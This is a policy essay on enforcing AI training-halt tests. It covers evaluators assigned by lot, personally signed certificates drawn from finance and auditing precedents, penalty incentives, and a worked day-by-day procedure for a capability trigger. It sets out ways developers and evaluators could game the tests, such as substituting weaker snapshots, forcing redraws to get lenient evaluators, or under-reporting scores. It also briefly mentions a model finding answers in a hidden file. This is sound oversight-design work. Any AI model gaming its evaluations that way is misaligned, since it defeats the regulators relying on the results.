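The Center for Financial Stability's *SEC Issues Special Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* notes that the SEC staff made no definitive recommendation. They suggested a roundtable for supporters and critics to discuss the options. The SEC held the roundtable in May 2013, and the new rules it adopted for rating agencies in August 2014 did not include an assignment system.

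The SEC therefore never had to show that assignment would fail, but critics had raised serious objections. Agencies sure of getting work would have less reason to compete on quality. The board would need a way to measure accuracy, but a rating on a 30-year mortgage security may take years to prove right or wrong. Investors might also treat an officially assigned rating as a government endorsement and stop doing their own research.

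Accuracy is easier to measure for AI, since a regulator can check an evaluator against control models within weeks. Official endorsement is also less of a concern, because a halt is an official decision anyway. The objection about competition applies more or less unchanged.

Timing also counted against assignment, because support was strongest just after the crisis and the urgency had gone by the time the SEC finished its study and roundtable. The agency also had an easy way to avoid the change, since the law required an assignment system only if the agency decided one was needed. A halt law that merely allows a regulator to assign evaluators by lot could easily end the same way, especially if no AI disaster happens while the regulator is deciding. Legislators who want assignment by lot would do better to require it in the law, with a start date and a minimum size for the pool.

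## Making certifying officials sign personally

Someone has to declare whether the model reached the halt threshold, however the regulator chooses the evaluator. Lawmakers have made named individuals in company reporting, auditing and banking answer for what they approve, to stop people from blaming one another for bad decisions.

A signature can identify who decided, make that person liable, and prompt them to check more carefully before signing. A rule can achieve one of these without the others. For example, American audit firms must tell a regulator which partner led each audit but sign the report in the firm's name, which identifies the partner without adding a penalty.

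### What the words commit the signer to

Suppose the registered plan forbids removing tasks, but the evaluator removes ten anyway and the score falls from 51% to 49.5%. An official could truthfully sign a certificate that reads "the model scored 49.5%". If it reads "under the registered plan, the model scored 49.5%", the statement is false, and anyone with the records can prove it. An official worried about being proved wrong would prefer to sign "the model is safe", because that is an opinion and almost impossible to disprove.

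How much a signer has to know can depend on a short qualification, as California's perjury law shows. An honest but mistaken belief is a defence, but section 125 of the state's penal code treats someone who states something without qualification, not knowing whether it is true, like someone who knows it is false. Adding "to the best of my knowledge" removes most of that risk, but it also rewards officials for not asking questions.

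Under section 418 of the UK Companies Act 2006, the directors' report must state that, so far as each director is aware, the auditor has all the relevant information, and that each director has taken all the steps they ought to have taken to find out. An executive at the developer could sign a similar statement about the list of models given to the evaluator.

| Wording | Effect on the signer |
|---|---|
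| "The model is safe" | Hardly any risk, since nobody can easily prove it false |
| "Under the registered plan, the score was 97 of 200" | Anyone with the records can check it |
| "To the best of my knowledge" | Protects a signer who never asked |
| "After taking all the steps I ought to have taken" | The signer needs to show what they checked |
| Penalty for "knowingly" false statements | Prosecutors must prove what the signer knew |
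| Penalty for "reckless" statements | Also covers a signer who ignored an obvious warning |
| Protection for statements made "in good faith" | Covers honest mistakes, including careless ones |
| Protection for statements "in good faith and reasonable" | Covers honest mistakes only if the signer had sensible grounds |

The last row is close to the wording of the Illinois law, which protects a developer's false statement about catastrophic risk only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. An executive's sincere belief in an absurd test result would therefore not protect the company.

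### Chief executives under Sarbanes-Oxley

The best-known personal certificate comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires a listed company's chief executive and finance chief to certify that they have reviewed each quarterly and annual report and that, based on their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact. They also accept responsibility for the company's internal controls and certify that they have evaluated them, which makes it harder to claim ignorance later. Section 906 adds criminal penalties of up to $1 million and ten years in prison for knowingly certifying a false report, or up to $5 million and 20 years for wilfully certifying one.

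Prosecutors have rarely used these penalties. The first chief executive they charged was Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company that had overstated its earnings by billions of dollars. All five of his finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud. Scrushy said they had hidden it from him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him on every count. Ten years after the Act, the Reuters columnist Alison Frankel asked in *Sarbanes-Oxley's lost promise* (2012) why so few chief executives had faced charges. Lawyers told her that layers of certificates signed by subordinates made it very hard to prove that a chief executive knew a report was false.

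Civil cases are easier to bring. In *SEC v. Jensen* (2016), a federal appeals court held that the SEC can sue officers who certify false reports, and that signing without a sufficient basis for believing the report does not satisfy the rule. An official who signed a halt certificate without reading it would probably fail that standard.

Losing a job is a much more common penalty than prison. *The Consequences to Managers for Financial Misrepresentation* (2008), by Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin, covers 2,206 people American authorities identified as responsible for misleading accounts between 1978 and 2006. By the end of the enforcement proceedings, 93% had lost their jobs and 28% had faced criminal charges. Most of these cases did not involve Sarbanes-Oxley certificates, and the sample leaves out people who were never caught. Still, the findings suggest that identifying the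 responsible person can matter even when prosecution is unlikely.

In the summer of 2002, the SEC ordered the heads of more than 900 large companies to swear to their recent accounts. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Utpal Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2007) found no meaningful market reaction. *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Beverly Hirtle, 2006) found that shares in bank holding companies, whose accounts are harder for outsiders to judge, rose slightly. Both studies measure what investors believed, so they are weak evidence on whether certification made the accounts more truthful.

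Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (2008) that after the Act, companies did less to inflate their reported earnings through accounting estimates and more through real business decisions, such as cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. An executive can honestly certify a profit produced in this way. The study can't separate the effect of the certificates from that of the rest of the Act, but halt tests could have a similar problem. If an official has to swear that the evaluator followed the plan, anyone who wants a low score has more reason to weaken the plan.

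### Naming the audit partner

Auditing is a closer comparison, because the person who signs is checking someone else's work. Britain began requiring the partner in charge of an audit to sign in their own name for financial years ending in or after April 2009. In *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (2013), Joseph Carcello and Chan Li compared audits before and after the change. After the change, companies' accounts showed fewer signs of manipulation, fewer companies only just met an earnings target, auditors qualified their opinions more often, and audit fees rose.

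The United States chose a milder rule. Since early 2017, audit firms have named the partner on a form that the audit regulator publishes in a searchable database. Lauren Cunningham, Chan Li, Sarah Stein and Nicole Wright studied the rule's first year in *What's in a Name?* (2019). They used a difference-in-differences analysis, comparing changes at affected companies with those at several groups of companies that the rule should have affected less. They found no consistent evidence that the rule had improved audits or raised fees. Li worked on both studies, so different outlooks between the two research teams probably don't explain the contrast.

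Signing may have an effect that appearing in a database does not, but the countries also differed in other ways. American partners already faced a strict regulator and frequent lawsuits, so a new rule had less to add. The first British signatures came just after the financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be careful, and a before-and-after comparison can't fully allow for that. *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate* (Allen Blay and colleagues, 2014) found little sign of improvement in the Netherlands, which introduced signatures in 2006.

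This evidence suggests that requiring a personal signature would bring a small benefit at most to a halt test. The British result also suggests that signing made auditors more willing to report a problem, which is good if they had been too lenient before but harmful otherwise.

### Britain's senior managers

After the financial crisis, British regulators found it hard to punish senior bankers, because responsibility for most decisions was spread across committees. The Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016, requires each bank to give regulators a written statement of what every senior manager is responsible for. If something goes wrong in a manager's area, regulators can act against that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

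The law Parliament passed in 2013 would have required managers to prove that they had taken reasonable steps. The government dropped this reversed burden of proof before the regime started, so the regulator has to prove that a manager did not take them.

The case of Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, shows how the regime works. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, which failed badly and locked many people out. Abarca had relied on a letter from the supplier saying the system would be ready. The regulator objected that much of the letter described what the supplier expected to happen, and that Abarca had not done enough to check it. In 2023, after a five-year case, it fined him £81,620. The bank itself paid £48.65 million.

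Regulators have punished few senior managers in this way. In its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), the Prudential Regulation Authority reported that about 95% of the firms it surveyed thought the regime had improved individual behaviour, though firms have an obvious reason to tell their regulator this. Still, a list of who is responsible for what is easy to write, and a halt rule could require one from the developer, the evaluator and the certifier before any test begins.

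### The retracted study on signing first

Designers of halt certificates may come across the claim that people are more honest if they sign a form at the top, before filling it in. *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient* (2012), by Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman, is the source of this claim. In its largest experiment, customers of a car insurer who signed first appeared to report driving about 10% more miles, which would have raised their premiums.

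The same researchers, joined by Ariella Kristal and Ashley Whillans, later tried to reproduce the effect. *Signing at the Beginning versus at the End Does Not Decrease Dishonesty* (2020) reports that they failed to find it in five further experiments and in a pre-registered repeat of one of the original laboratory studies with 1,235 people. In 2021 the research blog Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper.

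None of the honesty messages tested in a trial of more than 600,000 taxpayers in Guatemala made a detectable difference to the tax they declared either. Stewart Kettle and colleagues, who report the trial in *Failure to CAPTCHA Attention* (2017), showed the messages just before taxpayers filed their returns online. One version asked taxpayers to declare that they would be truthful.

A short declaration therefore seems unlikely to make people honest by itself. There is better evidence for telling people early that they will have to explain their reasoning. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that this tends to improve judgement when people don't know what their audience wants to hear. People who know their audience's views shift towards them, and those who learn only after deciding that they must explain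 themselves mostly defend their decision. The certifier of a halt test should therefore know from the start that they will sign and explain the result, but they will usually know what result the developer and the government want, which may bias their judgement.

### How California's SB 1047 lost its perjury clause

The closest precedent in AI is SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that covered only the largest models. Its April 2024 draft, as quoted in the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), already required the developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign an annual certificate of compliance under penalty of perjury.

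The draft of 5 June kept that clause but made the underlying promise easier to keep. Under the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a developer could avoid many duties by showing that a model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. Earlier wording required the developer to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of such a capability. The June draft instead required "reasonable assurance", which it defined as less than full or practical certainty.

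The developer also had to certify the basis for this exemption under penalty of perjury. This certificate was the one most like a halt decision, but it was also the one for which the draft did not say which officer should sign. A developer that made a good-faith error stayed within the law if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model. It could not rely on a test with a foreseeable weakness, which included any weakness that a comparable developer or a recognised standards body had already identified. This definition is useful because an outsider can check it without guessing what anyone was thinking.

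In its analysis of 18 June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) proposed removing the exemption. It kept the developer's annual certificate and added one from an accredited outside auditor, starting in 2028.

Critics warned that company founders could go to prison for misjudging a model. Wiener answered that perjury requires a deliberate lie, but he removed the perjury clause in August. In the version the California Legislature passed, the same officer signed a "statement of compliance", with no mention of perjury. The statement had to describe how the officer had verified compliance, which materials they had reviewed and what testing supported it, and give contact details for any third parties they had relied on. The lead auditor would also sign the outside audit. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September because he objected to regulating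 models by their size and cost, and he did not cite the signature as a reason.

The final wording weakened the legal threat but required more of the signer, and it may be the better version for a halt test. Prosecutors would struggle to prove that a chief technology officer knew a model was dangerous, but anyone reading the statement could see if the officer had looked at only a three-page summary. The timing would have to change, because the first statement could be filed up to 30 days after the developer began using the model, when a halt certificate would do little good.

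### Who signs under the 2026 laws

At least one current AI law, in Illinois, requires a named person to sign. The lead auditor must sign the yearly audit report, "certifying the results of the audit", though the law doesn't explain what that means. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's guide, notes that the similar laws in California and New York don't require an audit, so no lead auditor has to sign under them.

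The proposed federal FRONTIER Act is much more specific. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the lead partner at the independent verification organization certifies that the report is accurate and omits nothing material, and that the organization was qualified, had no conflicts of interest and followed the rules. None of these statements is qualified by "to the best of my knowledge". When the developer describes how it will fix any problems, the same partner has seven days to sign an opinion on whether the fixes are adequate.

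The penalties are weaker than the wording suggests. The bill forbids the organization only from knowingly making misstatements, and its rules on assessments set no separate fine for the partner. If a model later causes a catastrophe, victims can sue the organization only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they must prove by clear and convincing evidence. General federal law would still make it a crime for the partner to lie to the government. The public might not learn the partner's name, since the published report may omit personal information whose disclosure would clearly invade someone's privacy.

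Both texts require only the outside checker to sign, whereas SB 1047 also required a signature from an executive at the developer. Leaving out the developer weakens a halt test, because only somebody inside the company can know whether it has a stronger model than the one it handed over, and that person should sign a statement saying whether it does.

### How signers protect themselves

An executive who has to sign for thousands of people's work usually asks those people to sign for their own parts. These junior certificates leave a record and give junior staff an occasion to object, but they can all be true while the final certificate is wrong. In a halt test, one engineer might certify that the time limit matched the plan, another that the server worked, and a third that the snapshot had the right hash. If nobody had to certify that the developer had no stronger model, the official at the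 top could sign without hearing that one existed. Publishing the list of junior certificates would let outsiders look for the missing one. The top signer could also be required to recalculate the score personally for a random sample of tasks, so that at least part of the certificate rested on their own work.

A signer can also hire a law firm or consultancy to say that the test was sound. Abarca's case suggests that a signer should rely on an expert's statement of fact only after checking that the expert was in a position to know it. A forecast or a promise from an interested party should count for little. The signer should also have to publish every opinion they asked for. Otherwise they could consult five firms and attach the most convenient answer, much as an evaluator could run five tests and report the lowest score.

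The evening before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, warned that cold weather could stop the rockets' seals from working. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation to launch. A vice president at the company's headquarters signed instead. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

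McDonald's refusal had no effect because someone else could sign in his place. A halt rule should name the signer before the training run and forbid substitutes except for illness or a conflict of interest. It also needs a default for when no signature arrives. If training continues by default, a signer can help the developer by doing nothing. If it stops, a signer can halt it by refusing to sign, without having to defend the decision.

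New York's financial regulator has a good way of making it harder for companies to avoid saying whether they complied with its cybersecurity rules. Each year, the companies it supervises must either certify that they materially complied or file an acknowledgment that they did not. The top executive and the head of information security sign whichever one applies. A halt certifier could likewise be required to sign one of three statements within a fixed time: the model reached the trigger, it did not, or the records do not allow a decision for stated reasons. The third would pause training for a few days while another body ruled on those reasons.

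### When the law punishes only one mistake

When a signer has any room for judgement, the result can depend on which error is fined more heavily. Suppose the law fines an official *M* for missing a trigger and *F* for declaring a needless halt, and the official thinks there is a probability *p* that the model has reached the trigger. Their expected fine is *p* × *M* if they let training continue and (1 − *p*) × *F* if they declare a halt. An official who cares only about the fines will therefore declare a halt when *p* is greater than *F*/(*M* + *F*).

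| Fine for a missed trigger | Fine for a needless halt | The official declares a halt if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | None | 0% |
| None | $100,000 | 100%, so never |
| $100,000 | $100,000 | 50% |
| $190,000 | $10,000 | 5% |

Officials do best to halt every model with any chance of having reached the line if the law punishes only missed triggers, and to let every model through if it punishes only needless halts. The last row matches the view, discussed earlier under the burden of proof, that a missed danger is 19 times as bad as a needless halt.

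Equal fines are neutral only if both mistakes are equally likely to be discovered. A developer that suffers a needless halt will spend heavily to prove it, while a missed trigger may stay hidden for months because nobody has a reason to repeat the test. If people discover 80% of needless halts but only 20% of missed triggers, equal fines make the official declare a halt only when *p* is above 80%. A developer could also later offer the official a job worth far more than $100,000, so banning such jobs for a few years may matter more than the size of the fine.

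Officials can also respond to harsh penalties by leaving. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter over reassuring statements made before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Luciano Maiani, the physicist who headed the national commission on major risks, resigned in protest, saying the commission could not work in such conditions. An appeals court acquitted the scientists in 2014. People with good reputations and other job options are the most likely to refuse a certifier's job on these terms.

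A better approach is to punish what the signer controls. An honest certifier who follows the plan can still be wrong, because a model just above the trigger will sometimes score below it by chance. Rather than fine certifiers for such errors, the law could penalise a certificate that doesn't follow from the plan and the records. The fine should be the same whichever side the certificate favours, so that the certifier has no reason to favour either. The certifier would still have little reason to worry about a weak plan, so whoever approved the plan should sign separately that the set-up passed its planted checks.

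### Officials with legal immunity

If several countries agreed to a halt rule, an international body might certify the results, and its staff would probably have immunity. The 1946 convention on the privileges and immunities of the United Nations bars national courts from trying UN officials for what they say, write or do in their official capacity. A perjury clause could not be enforced against a certifying official with this immunity unless the organisation waived it.

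There are good reasons to keep some immunity. In the 1990s, Malaysian companies sued Param Cumaraswamy, a UN expert on the independence of judges, for tens of millions of dollars over comments he made to a magazine. The International Court of Justice advised in 1999 that he was immune. A developer that lost billions of dollars to a halt could similarly sue whoever signed the certificate, and a government could arrest an official to stop them from signing.

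The UN convention deals with abuse by giving the Secretary-General the right and the duty to waive an official's immunity when the immunity would obstruct justice and waiving it would not harm the UN's interests. In August 2005, for example, Kofi Annan waived the immunity of Alexander Yakovlev, a UN purchasing officer, at the request of American prosecutors. Yakovlev pleaded guilty the same day to charges that included wire fraud. But the decision to waive immunity belongs to the head of the organisation, who may depend on the governments that wanted the false certificate. A halt treaty could narrow this discretion by requiring a waiver whenever an independent panel finds that an official knowingly signed a false statement, while keeping full immunity for honest mistakes.

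The organisation can also discipline its own staff without involving a court. The UN can fine, demote or dismiss its staff, and a treaty could bar a dishonest certifier from similar work elsewhere. These penalties are weaker for officials on loan from a national government, which can promote them when they return. The treaty could require certifiers to be permanent staff, or at least exclude nationals of the developer's country and of that country's main competitors.

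Finally, the treaty can attach consequences to the certificate itself. If a review finds that a pass was false, the pass lapses and training stops until a new test, and if a halt was false, the developer may resume at once. These consequences apply even if the official has retired to a country that will not extradite them.

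## Running the four measures together in one halt procedure

A signed halt certificate is worth little if the test plan was vague or the developer picked the evaluator, so a halt rule has to fit the four measures into one procedure. For the hacking test, with its trigger at 50%, the steps could run as follows:

| Day | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standards body | Registers the plan, publishing its rules in full and a hash of the sealed tasks |
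| 2–14 | Outside reviewer | Checks the plan and can send it back |
| 15 | Developer | Publishes the hash of the snapshot and signs a list of its other large models |
| 16 | Registry | Draws two of the five approved evaluators and a separate set of 200 tasks for each |
| 17–30 | Evaluators | Run the planted checks and then the tasks, logging every attempt |
| 31 | Evaluators | Publish hashes of their records, then send the records to the certifier |
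| 32–36 | Certifier | Recalculates both scores and applies the decision rule |
| 37 | Named official | Signs one of three statements: reached, not reached or undecidable |

The registry uses a public random number to pick one of the ten possible pairs of evaluators. The two evaluators publish the hashes of their records before either sees the other's score, so neither can adjust its result in response.

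Suppose the model solves 102 tasks for one evaluator and 105 for the other. The certifier pools the results and gets 207 out of 400, or 51.75%. The official signs a statement that the model with the published hash solved 207 of 400 tasks under the registered plan and so reached the trigger.

### The evaluators report 47% and 53%

Two honest evaluators will get scores at least this far apart about a quarter of the time, purely because they use different tasks. The gap is therefore no reason to suspect either of them. But the result depends entirely on how the rule combines the scores, which are 94 and 106 out of 200:

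| Decision rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Halt if either evaluator reaches 50% | Halt |
| Halt only if both reach 50% | Continue |
| Pool the tasks and halt at 50% or more | Halt, at exactly 200 of 400 |
| Pool the tasks and halt above 50% | Continue |
| Developer must show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 50% (halt at 184 or more) | Halt |
| Others must show with 95% confidence that it is above 50% (halt at 217 or more) | Continue |

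The certifier should not get to choose among these six rules. If the plan didn't cover conflicting scores, the certifier could pick one knowing which three would stop the model. Under the compromise suggested earlier, which pools scores within 10 percentage points of each other, the model stops because the registered trigger is "at least 50%".

A gap of more than 10 points would bring in a third evaluator. The plan could then use the middle of the three scores, so that one lenient evaluator's extremely low score couldn't drag the result down. For a gap of six points, a third evaluator would add about two weeks and might well not resolve the disagreement, because if the model's true rate is 50%, the third score is almost equally likely to fall on either side of the halt threshold.

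### A software fault spoils 15 tasks

Suppose a server at the first evaluator fails while the model is working on 15 tasks that it hasn't yet solved. The model solves 96 of that evaluator's other 185 tasks and 98 of the second evaluator's 200.

| Treatment of the 15 tasks | Pooled score | Halt? |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 194 of 400 (48.5%) | No |
| Leave them out | 194 of 385 (50.4%) | Yes |
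| Repeat them, and the model solves 5 | 199 of 400 (49.75%) | No |
| Repeat them, and the model solves 8 | 202 of 400 (50.5%) | Yes |

The plan in the example requires the evaluator to repeat interrupted attempts. As with any change during a run, an outside arbitrator who hasn't seen the scores decides whether the server failure is on the registered list of faults. The arbitrator works from the server's log and has two days to decide.

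The evaluator should repeat only the attempts that the fault interrupted. Each task allows five attempts, and one success is enough, so a model with a 20% chance per attempt has a 67% chance of solving the task. If the model had already failed three times and then got five fresh attempts, it would have eight in all, and the chance of at least one success in eight attempts is 83%.

If the fault isn't on the list, the run becomes void, training pauses, and the standards body registers a new test. Nobody should improvise a remedy. The plan should also void the run if a listed fault affects too many tasks, perhaps more than 20 out of 200.

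Ning and colleagues faced similar problems in their audits of AI research agents. Their protocol keeps every attempt in the record, including timeouts and infrastructure failures. In one audit they changed the timeout rule after registration, labelled the change and reported the result under both versions; the verdict was the same. In another, one altered observation left 59 of 60 pairs of runs usable, and they recorded that check as incomplete. Such strictness is cheap when sessions cost little, as in one of their audits, where 504 sessions cost $61. But a halt test that counted as incomplete whenever one task in 60 was unusable might never finish.

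### The developer supplies a new version

Two days after the draw, the developer says it has fixed a bug and wants the evaluators to test the corrected model. The corrected model's hash doesn't match the published one. The plan requires the evaluators to test the registered snapshot, so they have nothing to decide. The corrected model needs its own test before the developer may train it further or use it.

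If the rule didn't cover this, the developer could supply a weaker model, or keep replacing the model so that no test ever finished. Ning and colleagues treat an audit as incomplete if the model's identity is wrong or unverified. That makes sense for a company that wants a certificate, because an incomplete audit leaves it without one, but a developer trying to avoid a halt might welcome an incomplete test. So if the developer can't produce the registered snapshot, the certifier should treat the trigger as reached until a new test shows otherwise.

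If a changed model requires a second registration, the two evaluators already drawn should test the replacement. When two of the five evaluators are lenient, the chance of drawing both is 10%. A developer that could force a new draw by changing its model would have a 41% chance of getting the lenient pair at least once in five draws.

Some changes are trivial, such as a fix to the software that sends requests to the model. Under the draft treaty in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a technical body approves a set of small modifications before training starts, and the developer reports each one it makes. A halt plan could contain a similar list, and any change not on it would count as a new version.

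Even an honest developer's model will change during the test if training continues. Suppose the score rises by one percentage point a week. A snapshot that scores 48% on day 15 passes, but by day 37 the model in training would score about 51%. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold. In a halt test, the pass would then cover only the snapshot. The rule must therefore either pause training during each test, which delays the developer by three weeks every time, or set the trigger low enough to allow for three weeks of progress.

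### Where the measures help each other

Registration fixes the plan that the official signs, and having to sign it gives the official a reason to read it. Because the duties are split between separate bodies, the certifier can also compare the evaluators' logs with the developer's computing records, so no single body controls all the evidence.

Drawing evaluators by lot makes collusion harder. A developer that knows who will test its models can spend years befriending them. If the evaluators change with each draw, the developer has to win over all five in advance or approach two strangers in the two weeks after the draw. But it may need to win over only one of the two. If an honest evaluator finds that the model solves 104 of 200 tasks, the other can prevent a halt by reporting 95. This gap of 4.5 percentage points would look like chance, so the certifier should repeat a random sample of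 each evaluator's attempts.

None of this makes up for a weak plan. If two evaluators agreed because they used the same bad set-up, the result would look more reliable than it is. The outside reviewer therefore has one of the most important jobs in the procedure, although that job ends before the developer hands over a model.

### Secrecy and the certifier's records

Other combinations of the measures conflict. The public can't see the sealed tasks, and the developer doesn't want the evaluators to copy its model. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, try to protect both the tasks and the model with a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a computer that encrypts the data it processes. The developer loads the encrypted model and the auditor loads the encrypted test. The hardware runs the test and signs a record that ties the hashes of the model, the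 test code and the data to one result. Users can later check that the model answering them is the one that was tested.

The prototype worked, but only with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which Schnabl and colleagues compressed to fit into the secure memory. Running the model there cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, against $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor, and was about 100 times slower. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, while the uncompressed model scored 58.9% on the graphics processor. A halt trigger set at 55% would therefore have stopped the uncompressed model but not the compressed one. Schnabl and colleagues expect newer hardware to cut the overhead to as little as five times and to remove the need to compress a model of this size.

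Larger models are still a problem because the secure mode on Nvidia's H100 chips works only on a single chip, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). The paper also casts doubt on whether existing hardware is secure enough for tests between rival countries.

Secrecy also conflicts with separation of duties, a more basic problem that better hardware would not solve. The prototype reveals only one overall result, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes devices that would do the same. A certifier who receives only "51%" can't see that a server failed during 15 tasks or that the model found the answers in a hidden file. The certifier needs the full record, so at least one outside body has to see the secrets. The hardware could still help check which model the evaluators tested.

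### Responsibility, expertise and time

When the work is divided, the official signs for things that other people did. Even if each body signs for its own step, a mistake can happen between steps, for example if the evaluator receives the wrong 200 tasks. The official could be personally responsible for these handovers, and could check them by comparing the hashes of the plan, the tasks and the snapshot with the published ones. This takes a few minutes and doesn't require an expert on AI.

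Random assignment can also conflict with the need for expertise. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review proposals to leave tests of the most serious dangers to public bodies whose staff have security clearances. They also cite a warning that a government's AI safety institute may be able to run such tests only on models developed in its own country. For some American models, the registry might then have only one eligible evaluator. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors without all the necessary skills could form consortia or hire subcontractors. The registry could draw a lead evaluator at random from a broad pool and then draw the specialists from a second list, so that the lead evaluator couldn't choose lenient specialists.

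The basic procedure takes 22 days from the snapshot to the signature. A week of repeated attempts and two weeks for a third evaluator would bring that to about six weeks, while leading developers release a new model roughly every two months. The standards body can save time by using the days before day 15 to prepare everything that doesn't require the model. It could also keep a reserve evaluator ready, though that means paying people who may not be needed.

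### When nobody decides in time

A default outcome removes a choice. For instance, a rule could stop the model whenever only one evaluator's score reaches the trigger, which leaves the certifier with nothing to decide. But this rule also causes many more needless halts. If the model's true rate is 45%, pooling 400 tasks leads to a halt about 2.5% of the time, and halting when either evaluator's score reaches 50% raises that to 17%. The rule also lets an evaluator who wants a halt cause one alone.

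The procedure also needs a default for a missing signature, and two similar draft treaties set opposite ones. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, training above a set amount of computing can't begin until American and Chinese inspectors at the site have both approved it in writing. Under *Article IV*, a draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, training may go ahead if the international authority hasn't replied within 30 days. The authority can extend this period as often as it likes, but it must give notice each time, and countries can appeal against excessive delays.

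Requiring both signatures gives each inspector a veto, which an inspector could use to hold back a commercial rival. The United States and China might hesitate to do this to each other for fear of retaliation. A French company would have less protection, because France would have no inspector with a veto.

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, inaction stops a training run, but it also cancels an emergency tightening of the computing limits. The head of the technical body can tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it.

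How often officials miss the deadline for signing a halt test depends partly on whether training continues or stops by default. If it continues, they will probably miss the deadline most often when the score is high. If it stops, a missed deadline benefits the developer's rivals, who have much less influence over the test than the developer does. Stopping therefore seems the better default, as long as the halt is short. A deputy named in advance could have seven days to review the same records and sign. If the deputy also failed to sign, the halt would continue, and the developer could ask a court to order a decision.

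The procedure needs a separate default for "undecidable" results. Ning and colleagues distinguish between audits that are inconclusive because of incomplete records and those that are inconclusive because of statistical uncertainty. In a halt test, incomplete records could lead to a new test while training is paused. Statistical uncertainty doesn't require a new test, because the burden of proof already determines which side loses when the evidence is unclear.

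### Proposals for treaties and pauses

No published proposal for an AI treaty or pause seems to combine all four measures. Most rely on limits on training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model), which governments can monitor without testing what the model can do. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls its version a "Compute Pause Button", and *The Closing Window* (2026) builds on the limits proposed by Scher and colleagues.

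In some respects, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues comes closest to combining the four measures. It separates the governing council from the technical body and the inspectors, and the inspectors' written approval resembles a personal signature. But the technical body can also pause training that shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", and the articles on governance and training don't define "worrisome", require a registered test or provide for random assignment. Each member of the council, initially the United States and China, can veto the technical body's decisions, so the United States could apparently veto a pause at an American company.

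Scholefield and colleagues would let an international network of AI safety institutes pause development if the risks were unacceptable. They cite a 2024 statement by the British institute that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe. The institutes would therefore have to rely heavily on their own judgement, and they would have no fixed score to cite if a government objected.

Some testing protocols are closer to the procedure in the example. Ning and colleagues combine a sealed registration with an independent authority and a countersignature, but their protocol is for claims of scientific discovery. *Position* (2026) proposes a pilot for safety claims, in which someone sets the pass marks before the evaluation and a verifier then reproduces the developer's evidence inside secure hardware. Either an independent body or the verifier may set the pass marks, so separating the two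 roles is optional.

### Choices made before any test begins

All four measures apply after someone has chosen a metric, so they cannot make up for choosing the wrong one. For example, Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that a limit on pretraining loss would treat GPT-4o and the far more capable o3 alike, because their losses were roughly the same.

A capability test can also measure something that matters little. Scholefield and colleagues describe researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model may answer biology questions well without being able to help a novice make a weapon. He suggests tests that would convince policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether the model helps non-experts do the work. Such a trial would probably take far longer than three weeks.

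Others care most about AI that speeds up AI research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists five principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors. Lorica also plans to track AI's share of the work of developing new models. A set of 200 sealed tasks can't measure that share directly, so a trigger based on it would need data from inside the company.

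Someone also has to set the threshold. Even for training compute, which is comparatively easy to count, the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would start regulating at anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a 10,000-fold range. Existential Risk Observatory's *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* leaves the safety institutes to decide when AI is too close to escaping human control. If the same institutes also ran the tests, they could change the result by moving the threshold. A rule could limit any new threshold to models whose training hasn't started, with a short emergency exception.

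The timing of tests also matters. If a rule requires a test only when total training compute doubles, a developer could make a gain like the one from GPT-4o to o3, much of which came from reinforcement learning, without triggering a test. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that secure chips could prove a developer had run automated tests at regular intervals during training. That would stop a developer from skipping a test, though somebody would still have to choose the interval.

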